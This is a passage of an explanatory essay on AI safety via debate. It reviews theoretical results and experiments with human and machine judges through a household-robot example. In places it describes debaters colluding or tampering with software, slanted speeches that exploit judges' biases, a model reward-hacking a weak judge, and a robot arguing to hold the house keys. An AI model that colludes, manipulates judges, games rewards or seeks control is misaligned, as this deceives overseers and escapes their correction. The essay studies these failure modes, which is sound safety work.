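Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, measured the owner's share of the work by counting the bits, or yes-or-no symbols, the judge has to read. In the pension case, combining the 100,000 end points two at a time takes 99,999 steps. The robot writes down the result of each step, and the opponent gives the number of a step whose result is wrong. The judge reads the seventeen bits of that number, then three more for the step's result and the two values it combined, for a total of twenty.

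More generally, a calculation with *s* steps needs at most log₂(*s*) + 3 bits. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say that a question a million bits long needs only about twenty, however complex it is. That figure is slightly low, because their formula allows up to 23 for a calculation of a million steps and 43 for one of a trillion. Even 43 is very few, but one of those bits could be whether a particular forecast about the fund is reasonable, which the owner might need a whole evening to decide.

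The result also assumes that the machines have unlimited computing power and that everyone knows exactly how the judge reaches a decision. It therefore doesn't address obfuscated arguments, because an opponent with unlimited power would always find the bad step. Brown-Cohen and colleagues list realistic debaters and human judgement among their open problems.

Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, worked out how much checking the owner needs when the opponent can't find the flaw. In their protocol, the opponent first checks how sensitive the robot's case is. If ρ is above an agreed limit, the robot loses at once. Otherwise the opponent picks a sub-claim by a weighted lottery, and the debate continues down the tree to one end point, which the owner judges. If the robot is lying, each run has at least a 1 in ρ^*d* chance of catching it, where *d* is now the number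 of levels.

Suppose a claim stands if at least six of its ten sub-claims are true, and the robot says eight are. If the claim is false, at most five are true, so at least three of the robot's eight are false. An opponent who picks one of the eight at random has at least a 3/8 chance of picking a false one. The chance of picking a false one at all five levels is at least about 1 in 135. The table gives the same calculation for other cases, with the same rule at every level.

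| Sub-claims needed, out of ten | Sub-claims the robot says are true | ρ | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 in 7,776 | about 23,300 |
| 6 | 8 | 2.7 | 1 in 135 | about 400 |
| 6 | 10 | 2 | 1 in 32 | about 95 |

In the first row, the debate takes the owner three times as much effort as checking every end point once, so it is worse than having no debate. In the last row, the owner could finish in a couple of days. So it matters a lot whether the robot can base its advice on several lines of evidence that would each survive a few mistakes, or only on one long chain of reasoning. A case for cheaper funds might well have several such lines of evidence, but a precise forecast of one fund's returns probably doesn't.

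Unlike the earlier guarantee, this one holds for every individual question, and following the rules honestly is each machine's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also proved that further rule changes can't improve the result much, as long as the protocol treats human judgement as a black box. The owner and the opponent between them still have to check roughly ρ^*d* end points, though doubly-efficient debate gives nearly all of that work to the opponent.

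### Two machines that agree too easily

All these protocols need an opponent that objects when it should, and it might not if both machines have made the same mistake. Two machines that learned about markets from the same forty years of data might both assume that the next forty will be similar, and then neither would attack that assumption. Defenders of debate can fairly reply that the method is meant to bring out what the machines know, and that no way of questioning them could bring out what they don't. But the owner could still lose the pension because of the shared mistake.

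Using a different kind of machine as the opponent should make shared mistakes less likely. But Irving and colleagues want the two sides equally strong, so that neither can tell lies the other can't refute, and the easiest way to do this is to use two copies of one machine. Different machines may also be less independent than they look. When *SLMJury (2026)* tested panels of three language models as judges, the best panel was only 0.06 percentage points more accurate than the best single model, because the top models shared most of their mistakes.

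Both machines might also gain from the owner handing over the keys, in which case the opponent could make a few weak objections and then give up. Irving and colleagues rely on the reward to prevent this, since a machine that gains only when the other loses gains nothing by helping it. They reject rewarding both machines for seeming honest, because the two could then agree on a consistent lie.

This is a good reply if the machines care only about winning the debate. A machine that expected to share control of the house might accept losing one debate to get it. Irving and colleagues also consider a machine that tampers with the software so that both sides win forever. They hope the other machine would report the tampering in order to win the debate, but admit that this leaves them uneasy.

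### A judge who errs in a predictable way

Even rare mistakes by the owner may be a serious problem. Suppose the robot's case for the new fund is sound, but the owner would wrongly reject one in a thousand of its end points. If these mistakes are random, like slips from tiredness, a dishonest opponent can't aim for them and has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning. But if the owner always makes the same mistakes, for example by distrusting any figure with a minus sign, there are about a hundred end points that the owner is certain to reject, and an opponent that knows the owner well needs to reach only one of them to win.

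Irving and colleagues saw a version of this danger in belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion. Some evidence suggests that debaters can exploit such habits. When judges in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases (2026)* didn't base their decision on inconsistencies in the story, they sided in 119 of 188 cases with the debater who used a bias. Machine judges have habits too. In most of the comparisons in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models (2026)*, at least 70 per cent of their errors consisted of endorsing a wrong answer.

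The honest machine can warn the owner about a trick, but the owner has to believe the warning. Irving and colleagues also suggest taking a majority vote of several judges. Five judges who are each right 80 per cent of the time, and who err independently, would reach the right verdict about 94 per cent of the time. If all five share a distrust of minus signs, the vote won't correct for it. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests a proposal from earlier theoretical work that juries should be diverse. An owner could perhaps ask an accountant, a sceptical cousin and a neighbour to help judge the pension debate, though few households would do this often.

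A better jury would not be enough to decide about the keys. Irving and colleagues note that two machines can't usefully debate the result of a coin flip if nobody ever reveals the coin. What the robot would do with the keys is hidden in much the same way.

The debate about the gift would end with the owner making a moral judgement, possibly the same one the robot thinks is mistaken. Irving and colleagues ask whether debate could lead people away from mistaken moral sentiments. They suggest starting with subjects on which people's unaided answers tend to be biased, and seeing whether a debate with more turns reduces the bias.

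## Experiments with people judging machines that argue

To test whether arguing machines lead people to the truth, researchers need questions with known answers, since otherwise they can measure only persuasion. The judges must not know those answers. The machine also has to argue for the wrong answer about half the time, so that a judge who always believes it scores about 50 per cent, the same as tossing a coin. If the machine were right 90 per cent of the time, that judge would score 90 per cent without weighing any of the arguments.

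Most of these experiments compare debate with what researchers call consultancy, in which one machine argues for one answer and the judge may question it, but nobody argues the other side. Researchers usually include it as the baseline for debate. It is also the condition closest to the household, where the owner hears one robot argue and has to find the objections themselves. The debate results show what the owner might gain by bringing in a second machine.

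### What the early experiments hid from the judge

In the first experiments, people debated questions about long stories. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues gave short arguments for a right and a wrong answer to judges who hadn't read the whole story. The arguments didn't make the judges more accurate, whether the debaters had one turn or two. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues hid the story from the judge altogether and found that debate worked better than a single adviser when the debaters were skilled people, but not when GPT-4 did the debating.

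By 2024 the models had improved. Akbir Khan and colleagues, who also hid the story from the judges, found that debates between language models helped both human and machine judges. Judges even became more accurate when the researchers made the debaters more persuasive. In the same year, a study led by Zachary Kenton used machine judges on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On these problems, debate had no consistent advantage over letting the judge answer alone.

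*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* suggests that some of the early success probably came from debaters finding evidence for the judge. A well-chosen quotation helps a lot when the judge can't see the story, especially if software has confirmed that it appears in the text. The owner is in this position when the robot has read a letter from the pension company and they haven't. A judge who can see the whole problem and still can't solve it needs a different sort of help, as the owner does when they have all 300 pages of the analysis in front of them.

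### A hundred questions about unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues used 507 human judges who weren't experts on the subjects, instead of hiding documents from them. The subjects were ten developments in science and technology, including quantum computers, images of black holes and supersonic aircraft. Each of the hundred questions was a choice between a true statement and a false one. One true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s and so held back an existing market. The false alternative was that the government paid for research into such flights and lost interest when they proved unworkable.

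Participants first said what they believed about the subject in general, such as whether anyone had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Carro and colleagues used these answers to roughly balance the numbers of people who started with correct and mistaken beliefs. Each participant then chose between the two specific statements, heard the arguments and chose again, without looking anything up. In the debates, two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each had three turns of up to 100 words. In the debate about supersonic flight, one copy pointed out that Concorde entered commercial service in 1976. The other answered, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist."

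Another group questioned one copy of the same model, which argued for whichever statement the researchers assigned it. The table compares the two groups.

| | Debate | Single adviser |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 80 |
| Right before the arguments | 38 (41.3%) | 41 (51.3%) |
| Right afterwards | 53 (57.6%) | 39 (48.8%) |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 | 16 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 | 18 |
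| Average confidence, out of 100 | 58, then 68 | 57, then 73 |

Debate corrected about a third of the people who started with the wrong answer and misled about a tenth of those who started with the right one. The single adviser changed people's minds more often than debate did and raised their confidence more, but it moved them away from the truth about as readily as towards it. Feeling much surer after talking to the robot is therefore not evidence that an owner has learned something.

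The gain from debate is hard to explain by chance, but the judges were still not very reliable afterwards. Fifty-three right answers out of 92 is only seven more than half, and a group of people tossing coins would do at least that well about one time in eleven. The nine-point gap between the two groups' final scores could also be luck, because each group had so few people. By the chess formula, a score of 57.6 per cent between equally matched debaters would put *t*, the value of being right, only slightly above zero, at about 53 rating points.

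Prior beliefs made a large difference. Debate raised the share of right answers from 20 to 44 per cent among people who began with a mistaken picture of the subject, and from 62 to 70 per cent among those who began with a correct one. The first group gained more but still did worse than if they had guessed at random. Salman Rahman and colleagues had run a similar test in 2025 on claims about COVID-19 and climate change, with judges who held either mainstream or sceptical beliefs. Debate did better than a single adviser there too, though Carro and colleagues report that the human judges in that test gained less from debate than their own judges did.

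Some answers in the key are open to question. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves, and no specialists checked them. They count as true, for example, the claim that 3D printing has enabled people to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed judge might reasonably dispute.

### Three judges instead of one

The best human result came from voting. Carro and colleagues retrospectively sorted people who had seen the same debate into 72 groups of three and took the majority answer in each group. The groups' accuracy rose from 43.1 per cent before the debate to 62.5 per cent after it. With votes weighted by the voters' confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8 to 65.3 per cent.

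Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. Across the experiments that supplied the voters, about 59 per cent of people were right after the debate. If three such judges err independently, their majority verdict will be right about 63 per cent of the time. The owner would need a jury of nearly ninety to be right 95 per cent of the time.

Other participants discussed the debate in small groups for up to ten minutes, but this didn't make them more accurate. Afterwards 62.2 per cent of them were right, compared with 63.0 per cent before, though their average confidence rose by about five points. So if the owner invites the accountant, the cousin and the neighbour to judge the pension debate, it may be best to have them write down their verdicts before they discuss it.

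The same researchers also tried panels of machine judges, giving each model a correct or mistaken belief to start from. In panels of three copies of one model, judges in the minority tended to switch to the majority view, somewhat more often when they were right than when they were wrong. Making the copies reach agreement lowered their accuracy from 49 to 44 per cent. In panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58 to 64 per cent, but these judges also had different invented personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

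### Detective stories and slanted speeches

*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, which appeared in the same month as Carro and colleagues' results, reports that people judging debates did little better than chance. Each of 369 people read one debate about a detective story with a known culprit. One language model accused the culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The rules forbade both models from inventing evidence. Judges didn't see the story and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the right side.

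In most of the debates, the researchers rewrote one side's speeches in ways that tend to impress people without making the case any stronger. They didn't change the facts of the story. They rewrote speeches accusing the culprit as often as speeches accusing the innocent suspect, so that they could separate the effect of the rewriting from the effect of being right.

On average, the slant moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side it favoured (95 per cent confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). This is half the difference between the first speaker's share of verdicts when the slant favoured them, 66.9 per cent, and their share when it favoured their opponent, 49.7 per cent. With no slant on either side, the first speaker won 70.8 per cent, so on the raw figures the slant helped only the second speaker. That may be chance, because only 72 people judged an unslanted debate. The researchers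 also kept only slanted versions that swayed at least one of six AI models and pushed none the other way, so a slant chosen at random would probably have a smaller effect.

The judges sided with the debater who accused the real culprit in about 51 per cent of the debates, with or without a slant. They did so 63 per cent of the time when that debater spoke first and 41 per cent when it spoke second. The researchers attribute this difference to speaking order, but each story kept the same order in every version, so the two stories in which that debater went first may have been easier.

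People were poor at noticing the slant. Fifty-five per cent reported biased debating when the debate was slanted, and 49 per cent reported it when it was not. Only 30 per cent of those who heard a slanted debate could say which side it favoured. These people followed the slanted side 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the others, though they were no better at finding the culprit. The researchers asked about bias only after the verdict, so noticing the slant may have helped these people resist it, or rejecting a side may have made them quicker to see bias in it. Familiarity with the particular technique gave no protection.

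Two-thirds of the judges explained their verdicts. Nine relied mainly on a contradiction in somebody's story, and all nine picked the right side. Eight of the nine had heard a slanted debate, and only two of those eight sided with the slanted speaker, compared with nearly two-thirds of everyone else who gave a reason. Eight people are too few to show that looking for contradictions would help the owner. Two out of eight is compatible with a true rate from about 3 to 65 per cent, so people like these may be no harder to sway than anyone else. All nine had also judged the same story, which was the easiest of the four.

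A larger group, 56 people, relied on physical evidence and were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for the rest. In the story of a missing necklace, the useful clue was heel marks in the carpet, and many judges went wrong by dwelling on a colonel with large pockets. Of the 34 who cited physical evidence there, 29 were right. This may not mean that the owner should rely on physical evidence too, because a judge whom the honest side has convinced will naturally mention that side's clue, and so the explanations may reflect whom people believed more than how they came to believe them.

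### An adviser that is usually right

The machines in these experiments were wrong half the time by design. The robot is probably right much more often than that, and its owner knows it. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) studied how people use such an adviser.

In a 2022 study, Samuel Bowman and colleagues let people talk to a language model while answering difficult questions. These people did better than either the model alone or people working alone. When Recchia and colleagues went back to the conversations about factual questions, they found that people who answered correctly had sent the model 4.5 messages on average, and people who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. Harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. But the pattern also fits a strategy of answering for yourself when you know the answer and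 accepting the model's answer when you don't. That strategy can beat both the person and the model without anyone catching the model in a mistake. It stops helping once the model can answer every question the person can, because the person can then do no better than accept the model's answers.

Recchia and colleagues then gave 192 people new questions and let them question GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 per cent of the time. People who only questioned it were right 69 per cent of the time, so on average they would have done better to accept its answers. People who also read short arguments for both answers were right 73 per cent of the time, which was not significantly different from the model's score.

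An owner could easily make the same mistake. Take the hundred disputes in which the robot is right ninety times. Suppose the owner catches half of its ten errors, which is impressive, but also rejects one in ten of its correct claims. They gain five right answers and lose nine, and finish with 86 instead of the 90 they would have had by always giving way. (They have still won five of the ten disputes in which they were right, and if one of those was about the keys, they may think it a good exchange.)

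In their main experiment, Recchia and colleagues recruited 106 freelancers to spend several weeks answering 48 questions each on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. Everyone saw a long answer from GPT-4 and could research it online. Half also got guidance from the same model on what to look into. The guidance gave no overall advantage. After their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answers, even the wrong ones.

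This is a problem for an owner who plans to spend the summer checking the robot's case for holding the keys. Looking things up is supposed to make them independent of the robot, but the robot's argument may have shaped what they look for and what they count as a good sign. The carbon monoxide meter avoids this problem because its reading doesn't depend on what the owner expects. Recchia and colleagues stress that they tested only simple kinds of help, not a full debate.

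### When the judge is a machine

Judging debates takes time, so developers would like to give the job to weaker AI models that they already trust. Results so far are mixed. When Carro and colleagues gave their science questions to machine judges without planting any beliefs in them, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8 to 90.4 per cent. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3 to 78.9 per cent, possibly by chance, and that of a small model, Gemma-3-4B, fell from 72.3 to 47.5 per cent. Most of these judges could already answer many of the questions correctly, so the debates had few facts to add.

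*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* describes more precisely when debate works. One model solved a coding or logic problem, a second copy of it said whether it agreed and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. Unlike the debaters in the science experiment, neither copy had to defend a position it would not have chosen. The researchers compared this setup with a single adviser in five pairings of debater and judge. They scored each judge on how well it recognised right and wrong answers, giving both equal weight.

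In three pairings the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points, chiefly because the judge approved fewer wrong solutions. In the other two it made no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge treated its objections as claims to check. In the two pairings where it didn't help, the critic was hardly better than the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the objections instead of testing them. The researchers acknowledge that five pairings are too few to establish a rule, but checking the objections would be sensible for people as well. For example, if the opposing machine says that page 212 of the pension analysis uses the wrong charge, the owner should check that page.

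Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement, and further rounds of rebuttal added nothing measurable. At home, one good objection might therefore help as much as a long argument. The problems were short enough for the judge to see in full, so this result doesn't contradict the theory that long debates let a judge settle harder questions.

These studies used debate to judge answers from finished models. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) used debate for its original purpose, which was to train a model. The model solved mathematics problems and earned a reward when a weaker model judged its answer correct. With no critic, it learned to give wrong answers that the judge accepted, so its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. Researchers call this reward hacking. When a second copy of the model earned rewards for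 convincing the judge that solutions were wrong, the judge stayed reliable for much longer.

Debate modestly improved the model's best accuracy, from 72.6 to 74.7 per cent. A model trained on the true answers reached 77.3, so debate closed a little under half of the gap. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy didn't collapse as training went on, since developers who lack the true answers can't tell when to stop training.

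The critic was also limited to 150 words or fewer. Without a limit, its objections grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge was too easily impressed by length. The limit prevented this, but it also cut explanations that might have helped. Kenton and colleagues expect that without such restrictions, training by debate will usually produce machines that exploit the judge. A critic that gains whenever the robot loses has a reason to attack even sound advice, so an owner who hires one should also limit the length of its objections.

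### Why the results with people conflict

Debate helped people with unfamiliar science but left them at about 50 per cent accuracy on detective stories. Part of the explanation may be that the science questions depended on facts. Once one side mentions that Concorde carried passengers, the other can say little in reply, and a judge who had forgotten about Concorde can change their mind at once. In the detective stories, both sides used the same evidence and disagreed about what it meant. The researchers had also picked the innocent suspect whom readers of the original story suspected most, so the false accusation was the most plausible one available.

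Carro and colleagues asked people for an answer both before and after the debate, and their debate group began below 50 per cent. The detective study had no earlier answer to compare with, so we can't tell whether its debate helped. If the false accusation was tempting enough, most people might have accused the wrong suspect without a debate, and 51 per cent could have been an improvement. The debate might also have made no difference.

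Confidence was a useful sign that a judge was right in only one of the two experiments. Judges who were at least 75 per cent confident after the science debates were right 74 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for all judges. In the detective experiment, the most confident judges were right less than half the time. Knowledge might explain this difference as well. Someone sure about Concorde may be remembering it, but someone sure about the colonel has only found one story more convincing than another. If so, an owner has better reason to trust their confidence about the pension fund's charges than about its prospects.

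The single adviser's failure is hard to interpret because the researchers told it which side to argue. A model that must defend a falsehood may do it badly or give itself away, so a robot that sincerely believed its mistake might be more convincing. But an adviser that chose its own side would usually choose the right one, and people would then do fairly well to believe it. So the experiment probably understates how often an ordinary adviser helps. It comes closest to the case the owner worries about, in which the robot argues just as capably whether it is right or wrong.

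### How far the robot is beyond these machines

In all these experiments, the gap between the judge and the machine was small compared with the one the owner faces. The science questions were hard only because they were unfamiliar, and anyone with an encyclopaedia and an hour could have settled most of them. In the training experiment, the judge could solve 67 per cent of the mathematics problems by itself, and the model it supervised initially solved slightly fewer. The widest measured gap was in one of the logic pairings, where the debater solved 62.5 per cent of the puzzles and its judge solved 12.5 per cent. Debate helped there, which is encouraging, but a judge that solves one puzzle in eight can still recognise what a solution looks like.

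The machines were also limited to a few hundred words, had no information about the person they were talking to, and hadn't practised on them. A household robot would have a record of which arguments had worked on its owner before.

A wider gap wouldn't necessarily favour the liar, because the honest machine would improve as well. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites earlier work in which larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but also became better critics. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate may work best when the judge is moderately weaker than the debaters, since it can do harm when the judge is their equal or much too weak. They didn't vary the gap directly, and their human judges, who were probably the furthest behind, gained more than most of the machines.

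The need for an answer key also limits how wide a gap anyone can test, because people can't mark the judges on a question that no person can answer. Mathematics offers a partial way around this. Researchers could take a claim that a machine proved first and a proof assistant later confirmed, and test whether mathematicians who haven't seen the proof can judge a debate about it. Nothing similar would work for the moral question about the gift, because an experimenter would have to settle it before marking a judge's verdict right or wrong. Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of their experiment for much the same reason.

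## When to believe a speaker one cannot check

Nobody can mark the robot's answer about the gift, but the owner can still ask whether the robot is a speaker worth believing. According to premise 4, someone who can neither answer an argument nor check it has no good reason to hold out against it. This overlooks the reasons people have for believing or doubting a claim because of who is making it. A reliable adviser may deserve belief after giving a poor argument, and a salesman may deserve doubt after giving a good one. (Whether an argument's conclusion can itself be a reason to reject the argument is a matter for the next section.)

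### Trust that isn't blind

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anything people tell one another, in or out of court. Nobody remembers being born, so everyone relies on testimony for their date of birth. Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, notes that the philosopher John Hardwig repeatedly said he believed many things without evidence. Hardwig could imagine collecting the evidence for some of them, but the world is too big and he had too little time.

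In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) concluded that "rationality sometimes consists in refusing to think for oneself", because an expert can judge matters in their field better than a layperson can. On this view, an owner who insisted on working out the pension alone would be less rational than one who took good advice.

Hardwig also called the layperson's trust blind, but Goldman (2001) argued in *Experts* that a novice who lacks an expert's reasons for a claim can still have reasons to think the expert's reasons are good. If a stranger in the street states a sophisticated piece of mathematics, for example, a listener has more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than if the stranger is a nine-year-old. In another of Goldman's examples, someone sitting in a parked car with their eyes closed hears a voice describing the passing traffic, then opens their eyes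 and sees that the speaker is blindfolded. They haven't checked any of the descriptions, but they no longer have any reason to believe them.

The novice's other option is to settle the question by assessing it directly. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* calls this extremely unpromising when experts disagree, because their training gives them such an advantage over the novice.

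### Five kinds of evidence about the robot

Goldman lists five things a novice can look at when two experts disagree: their arguments, their ratings and credentials, their interests, their past records, and how many other experts agree with each. The household has only one expert unless the owner brings in a second machine, so some of these help the owner less than they help the novice.

A novice can learn something from an argument even without being able to assess its premises. Goldman thinks an expert who rebuts every point probably knows more than an opponent who never manages to, though he warns that quick, polished replies are a poor sign of expertise because debaters can practise them. This might help an owner watching two equally able machines argue. When the robot argues with its owner, though, it will probably have an answer to every objection whether it is right or wrong, so its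 answers only confirm that it argues better than the owner does.

Agreement between experts is stronger evidence if they reached their opinions separately. Suppose the robot and a second machine are each right nine times out of ten about funds like this one, and the owner starts out undecided. After the robot makes its claim, the odds that it is true are 9 to 1. They rise to 81 to 1 if the second machine works independently and agrees, but stay at 9 to 1 if it is a copy that always gives the robot's answer. Goldman gives the similar example of a guru whose followers accept everything he says.

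Goldman also shows that the second machine can be useless even if it isn't a perfect copy of the robot. If it agreed with the robot 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the robot was right, its agreement would add no evidence. The owner needs a machine that is less likely to agree when the robot is wrong. If it agreed 90 per cent of the time when the robot was right and 60 per cent when it was wrong, its agreement would raise the odds that the robot was right from 9:1 to 13.5:1. Goldman thinks people in the same field often share some influence, so a few independent experts can outweigh a larger number who all follow the same leaders.

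Goldman treats credentials as another form of agreement, because examiners certify people who have mastered what the examiners consider fundamental. A gas-safety body could certify the robot for boilers, since its inspectors can take a boiler apart and check whether the robot was right. But examiners can't mark answers that only the robot could have worked out. The certificate also may not apply to next year's version of the robot. Goldman thinks people trained by a proven expert will probably have similar expertise, but an owner can't assume that an updated robot will be as reliable as the one that was certified.

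Interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 study by Mark Friedberg and colleagues of published research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies that non-profit organisations had sponsored, 38 per cent reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those that drug companies had sponsored. The owner should want to know whether the robot's maker earns a commission on the new pension fund. In the dispute about the keys, the robot is recommending itself. (A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to spot, as Goldman says, and the same would be true of a bias that every household robot shared.)

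Goldman thinks a speaker's past record may be the novice's best evidence. His example is the claim that there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Ordinary people today can't tell whether this is true, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will be able to. A novice can note who made such predictions correctly, and so recognise expertise without acquiring it. A correct answer is unlikely to be luck when there are thousands of possible answers, as when a doctor picks the one medicine that works. An owner who has lived with the robot for years can keep notes on how often it is right, whereas a juror has no chance to investigate the record of an expert witness.

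### True statements chosen to mislead

The experiments on conspiracy theories showed that a speaker can mislead people with accurate information. Yudkowsky (2007), in *What Evidence Filtered Evidence?*, imagines a clever arguer whose job is to sell a box that might contain a diamond. The arguer must tell the truth but can leave things out. The arguer points out that the box has a blue stamp, which is more common on boxes with diamonds than on empty ones. The stamp is real evidence, but if the listener has to count every favourable sign at full value, an arguer with enough signs to choose from can make them believe anything.

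Yudkowsky answers that the listener has learned two things: that the box has a blue stamp, and that this speaker chose to mention it. How much the stamp should count depends on how the speaker chooses what to mention. He calls evidence selected in this way *filtered evidence* and works through an example with a biased coin. The same method applies to the pension.

Suppose there are twenty separate pieces of evidence about whether the new fund is better. If it is better, each piece has a 60 per cent chance of favouring it, and if it isn't, a 40 per cent chance. The owner starts with even odds, picks five pieces at random, and finds that all five favour the new fund. Each piece multiplies the odds by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, so all five multiply them by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The owner should now be about 88 per cent confident that the new fund is better.

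Now suppose the robot searches all twenty pieces for favourable ones and shows the owner five. The owner learns only that at least five were favourable. This would happen 99.97 per cent of the time if the new fund is better and 94.9 per cent of the time if it isn't. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 1.05, so the owner should be only about 51 per cent confident that the new fund is better, even if the five facts are the same ones as before.

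If the owner knows that the robot always shows every favourable piece of evidence it finds, and the robot stops after five, the other fifteen must have been unfavourable. The odds then fall by a factor of about 58, and the owner should be less than 2 per cent confident. The table shows how the odds change in each case and with longer lists.

| Favourable pieces shown | Owner picked them at random | Robot searched, and found at least this many | Robot searched, and found exactly this many |
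|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | × 7.6 | × 1.05 | ÷ 58 |
| 10 | × 58 | × 3.6 | no change |
| 12 | × 130 | × 10.5 | × 5.1 |
| 15 | × 438 | × 78 | × 58 |

The last two columns also illustrate a comment Yudkowsky made under his post. While a clever arguer is still talking, the listener's confidence should rise with each new point, but it should drop sharply when he says "Therefore", because he evidently has none left. If a robot has listed ten favourable pieces and is still going, the odds are 3.6 to 1, but if it has nothing to add after the tenth, they return to even. An owner who has told the robot to be brief, as the earlier experiments on persuasion suggested, loses this clue, because the robot may have stopped only to follow that instruction.

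The length of the pension analysis is weak evidence for the same reason. If the robot had a thousand pieces of evidence to search, about 400 would favour the new fund even if it was the worse one, and those 400 could easily fill 300 pages.

The owner can avoid the filter by choosing the evidence themselves. They could pick five of the fund's past twenty years at random and look up the returns. They could also ask the robot for all twenty, but then they would need a way to know the list was complete.

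Yudkowsky warns against using filtering as an excuse to ignore every unwelcome argument. Someone who already knows the case on both sides has no reason to think that one more hostile speaker is hiding anything new. Not every filter misleads, since any short answer leaves things out. An honest robot that chose the five most informative pieces would be more helpful than one that chose five at random. The numbers above work only because the owner knows how the robot made its selection. The economist Robin Hanson commented under the post that people really want to know which filters doctors, lawyers, parents and others typically apply. Nobody could yet tell the owner much about the filters a household robot typically applies.

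### The case for taking the robot's word

An owner who distrusts the robot's selection of evidence might still trust its conclusions if it has usually been right. Bostrom's principle of deference, which the EA Forum's *Principle of epistemic deference* describes as a rule of thumb, rests on this sort of reliability. The principle concerns what a superintelligence *believes*, but the owner hears only what the robot *says*, so it helps the owner only if the robot says what it believes.

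The philosopher Linda Zagzebski defends a stricter kind of deference to human authorities, in which the authority's judgement replaces your own reasons. Lange calls this preemptionism and examines whether it holds up when extended to machines. The main argument for it is that if an authority is right more often than you are, mixing your own opinion with its judgement will usually make you less accurate than deferring completely.

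Suppose the robot is right 95 per cent of the time. The owner, judging each claim on its merits, accepts 80 per cent of its true claims and rejects 30 per cent of its false ones. Out of a thousand claims, 950 are true and 50 are false. The owner correctly accepts 760 and correctly rejects 15, so they are right 77.5 per cent of the time. They would have been right 95 per cent of the time by always deferring. Of the 205 claims they rejected, 190 were true, so when the owner decides a claim is wrong, there is about a 93 per cent chance that the robot is right.

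Lange thinks the usual objections to preemptionism are worse for machines. Authorities can overlook something that a layperson knows, and a machine's impressive results may lead people to assume that it has considered everything. People can also get stuck trusting a bad authority because everyone around them does. Human experts hesitate or contradict themselves, which gives people a chance to notice the problem, but Lange thinks machines give fewer such signs and can shape what their users see. Someone who replaces their own reasons with an unexplained verdict also ends up with no reasons at all. A doctor who does this with an AI's diagnosis may not know which features of the scan the AI relied on.

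That last objection is weaker against a household robot because the robot explains itself at length, though the owner may not know whether the explanation describes how it reached its view. A preemptionist could also reply that the owner still has their old reasons and has only stopped counting them.

Lange's alternative is a total-evidence view, in which the machine's output is one reason among others, though often a very strong one. The user defers by default but withholds or reconsiders in any of four situations:

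- the claim lies outside the field in which the machine has proved itself;
- there are signs of systematic bias or repeated errors;
- a comparably reliable person or machine disagrees;
- the user has a reason of their own that the machine plausibly didn't consider.

Before the owner has bought a meter, this rule tells them to believe the robot about the boiler, assuming it has a good record with boilers. On the pension, they should stop deferring if an equally good machine objects. They might also have a private reason, such as a plan to retire at 55 that they haven't mentioned to anyone. Lange suggests that a user in this position could give the machine the new information and ask again. The gift and the keys probably fall under the first exception, because the robot has no proven record in moral questions or in running a house that nobody can take back from it. (Moral claims raise further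 problems for deference, which come up in "What the owner loses by losing the argument".)

This seems the more sensible view, but it is closer to preemptionism than it might appear. Outside the four exceptions, Lange also tells the user to defer. And if the owner is a poor judge, counting their own opinion hardly changes the probability that a claim is true. With the figures above, a claim has a 93 per cent chance of being true if the owner rejects it and 96 per cent if they accept it. A preemptionist would say 95 for both. The two views differ more when the owner is a better judge. If the owner rejected 90 per cent of false claims instead of 30, a claim they rejected would have only an 81 per cent chance of being true.

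Lange concedes that few current systems would easily qualify as authorities, because a system would have to show sustained accuracy in its field and give users ways to notice when something has gone wrong. He thinks some narrow medical-imaging systems come close.

### When one mistake costs more than the other

So far every mistake has counted the same, but when the owner has to decide whether to act on a claim, some mistakes are much worse than others. Suppose acting on a false claim causes a loss of 100 and refusing to act on a true one causes a loss of 1. An owner who always defers acts on a false claim 5 per cent of the time, so the expected loss per claim is 0.05 × 100 = 5. An owner who judges each case acts on a false claim 3.5 per cent of the time and wrongly refuses 19 per cent of the time, so the expected loss is 0.035 × 100 + 0.19 × 1 = 3.69. Judging each case therefore gives a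 smaller expected loss, even though the owner is right much less often.

An owner who always refused would do even better, with an expected loss of only 0.95. When one kind of mistake is a hundred times worse than the other, a poor judge should avoid the worse kind.

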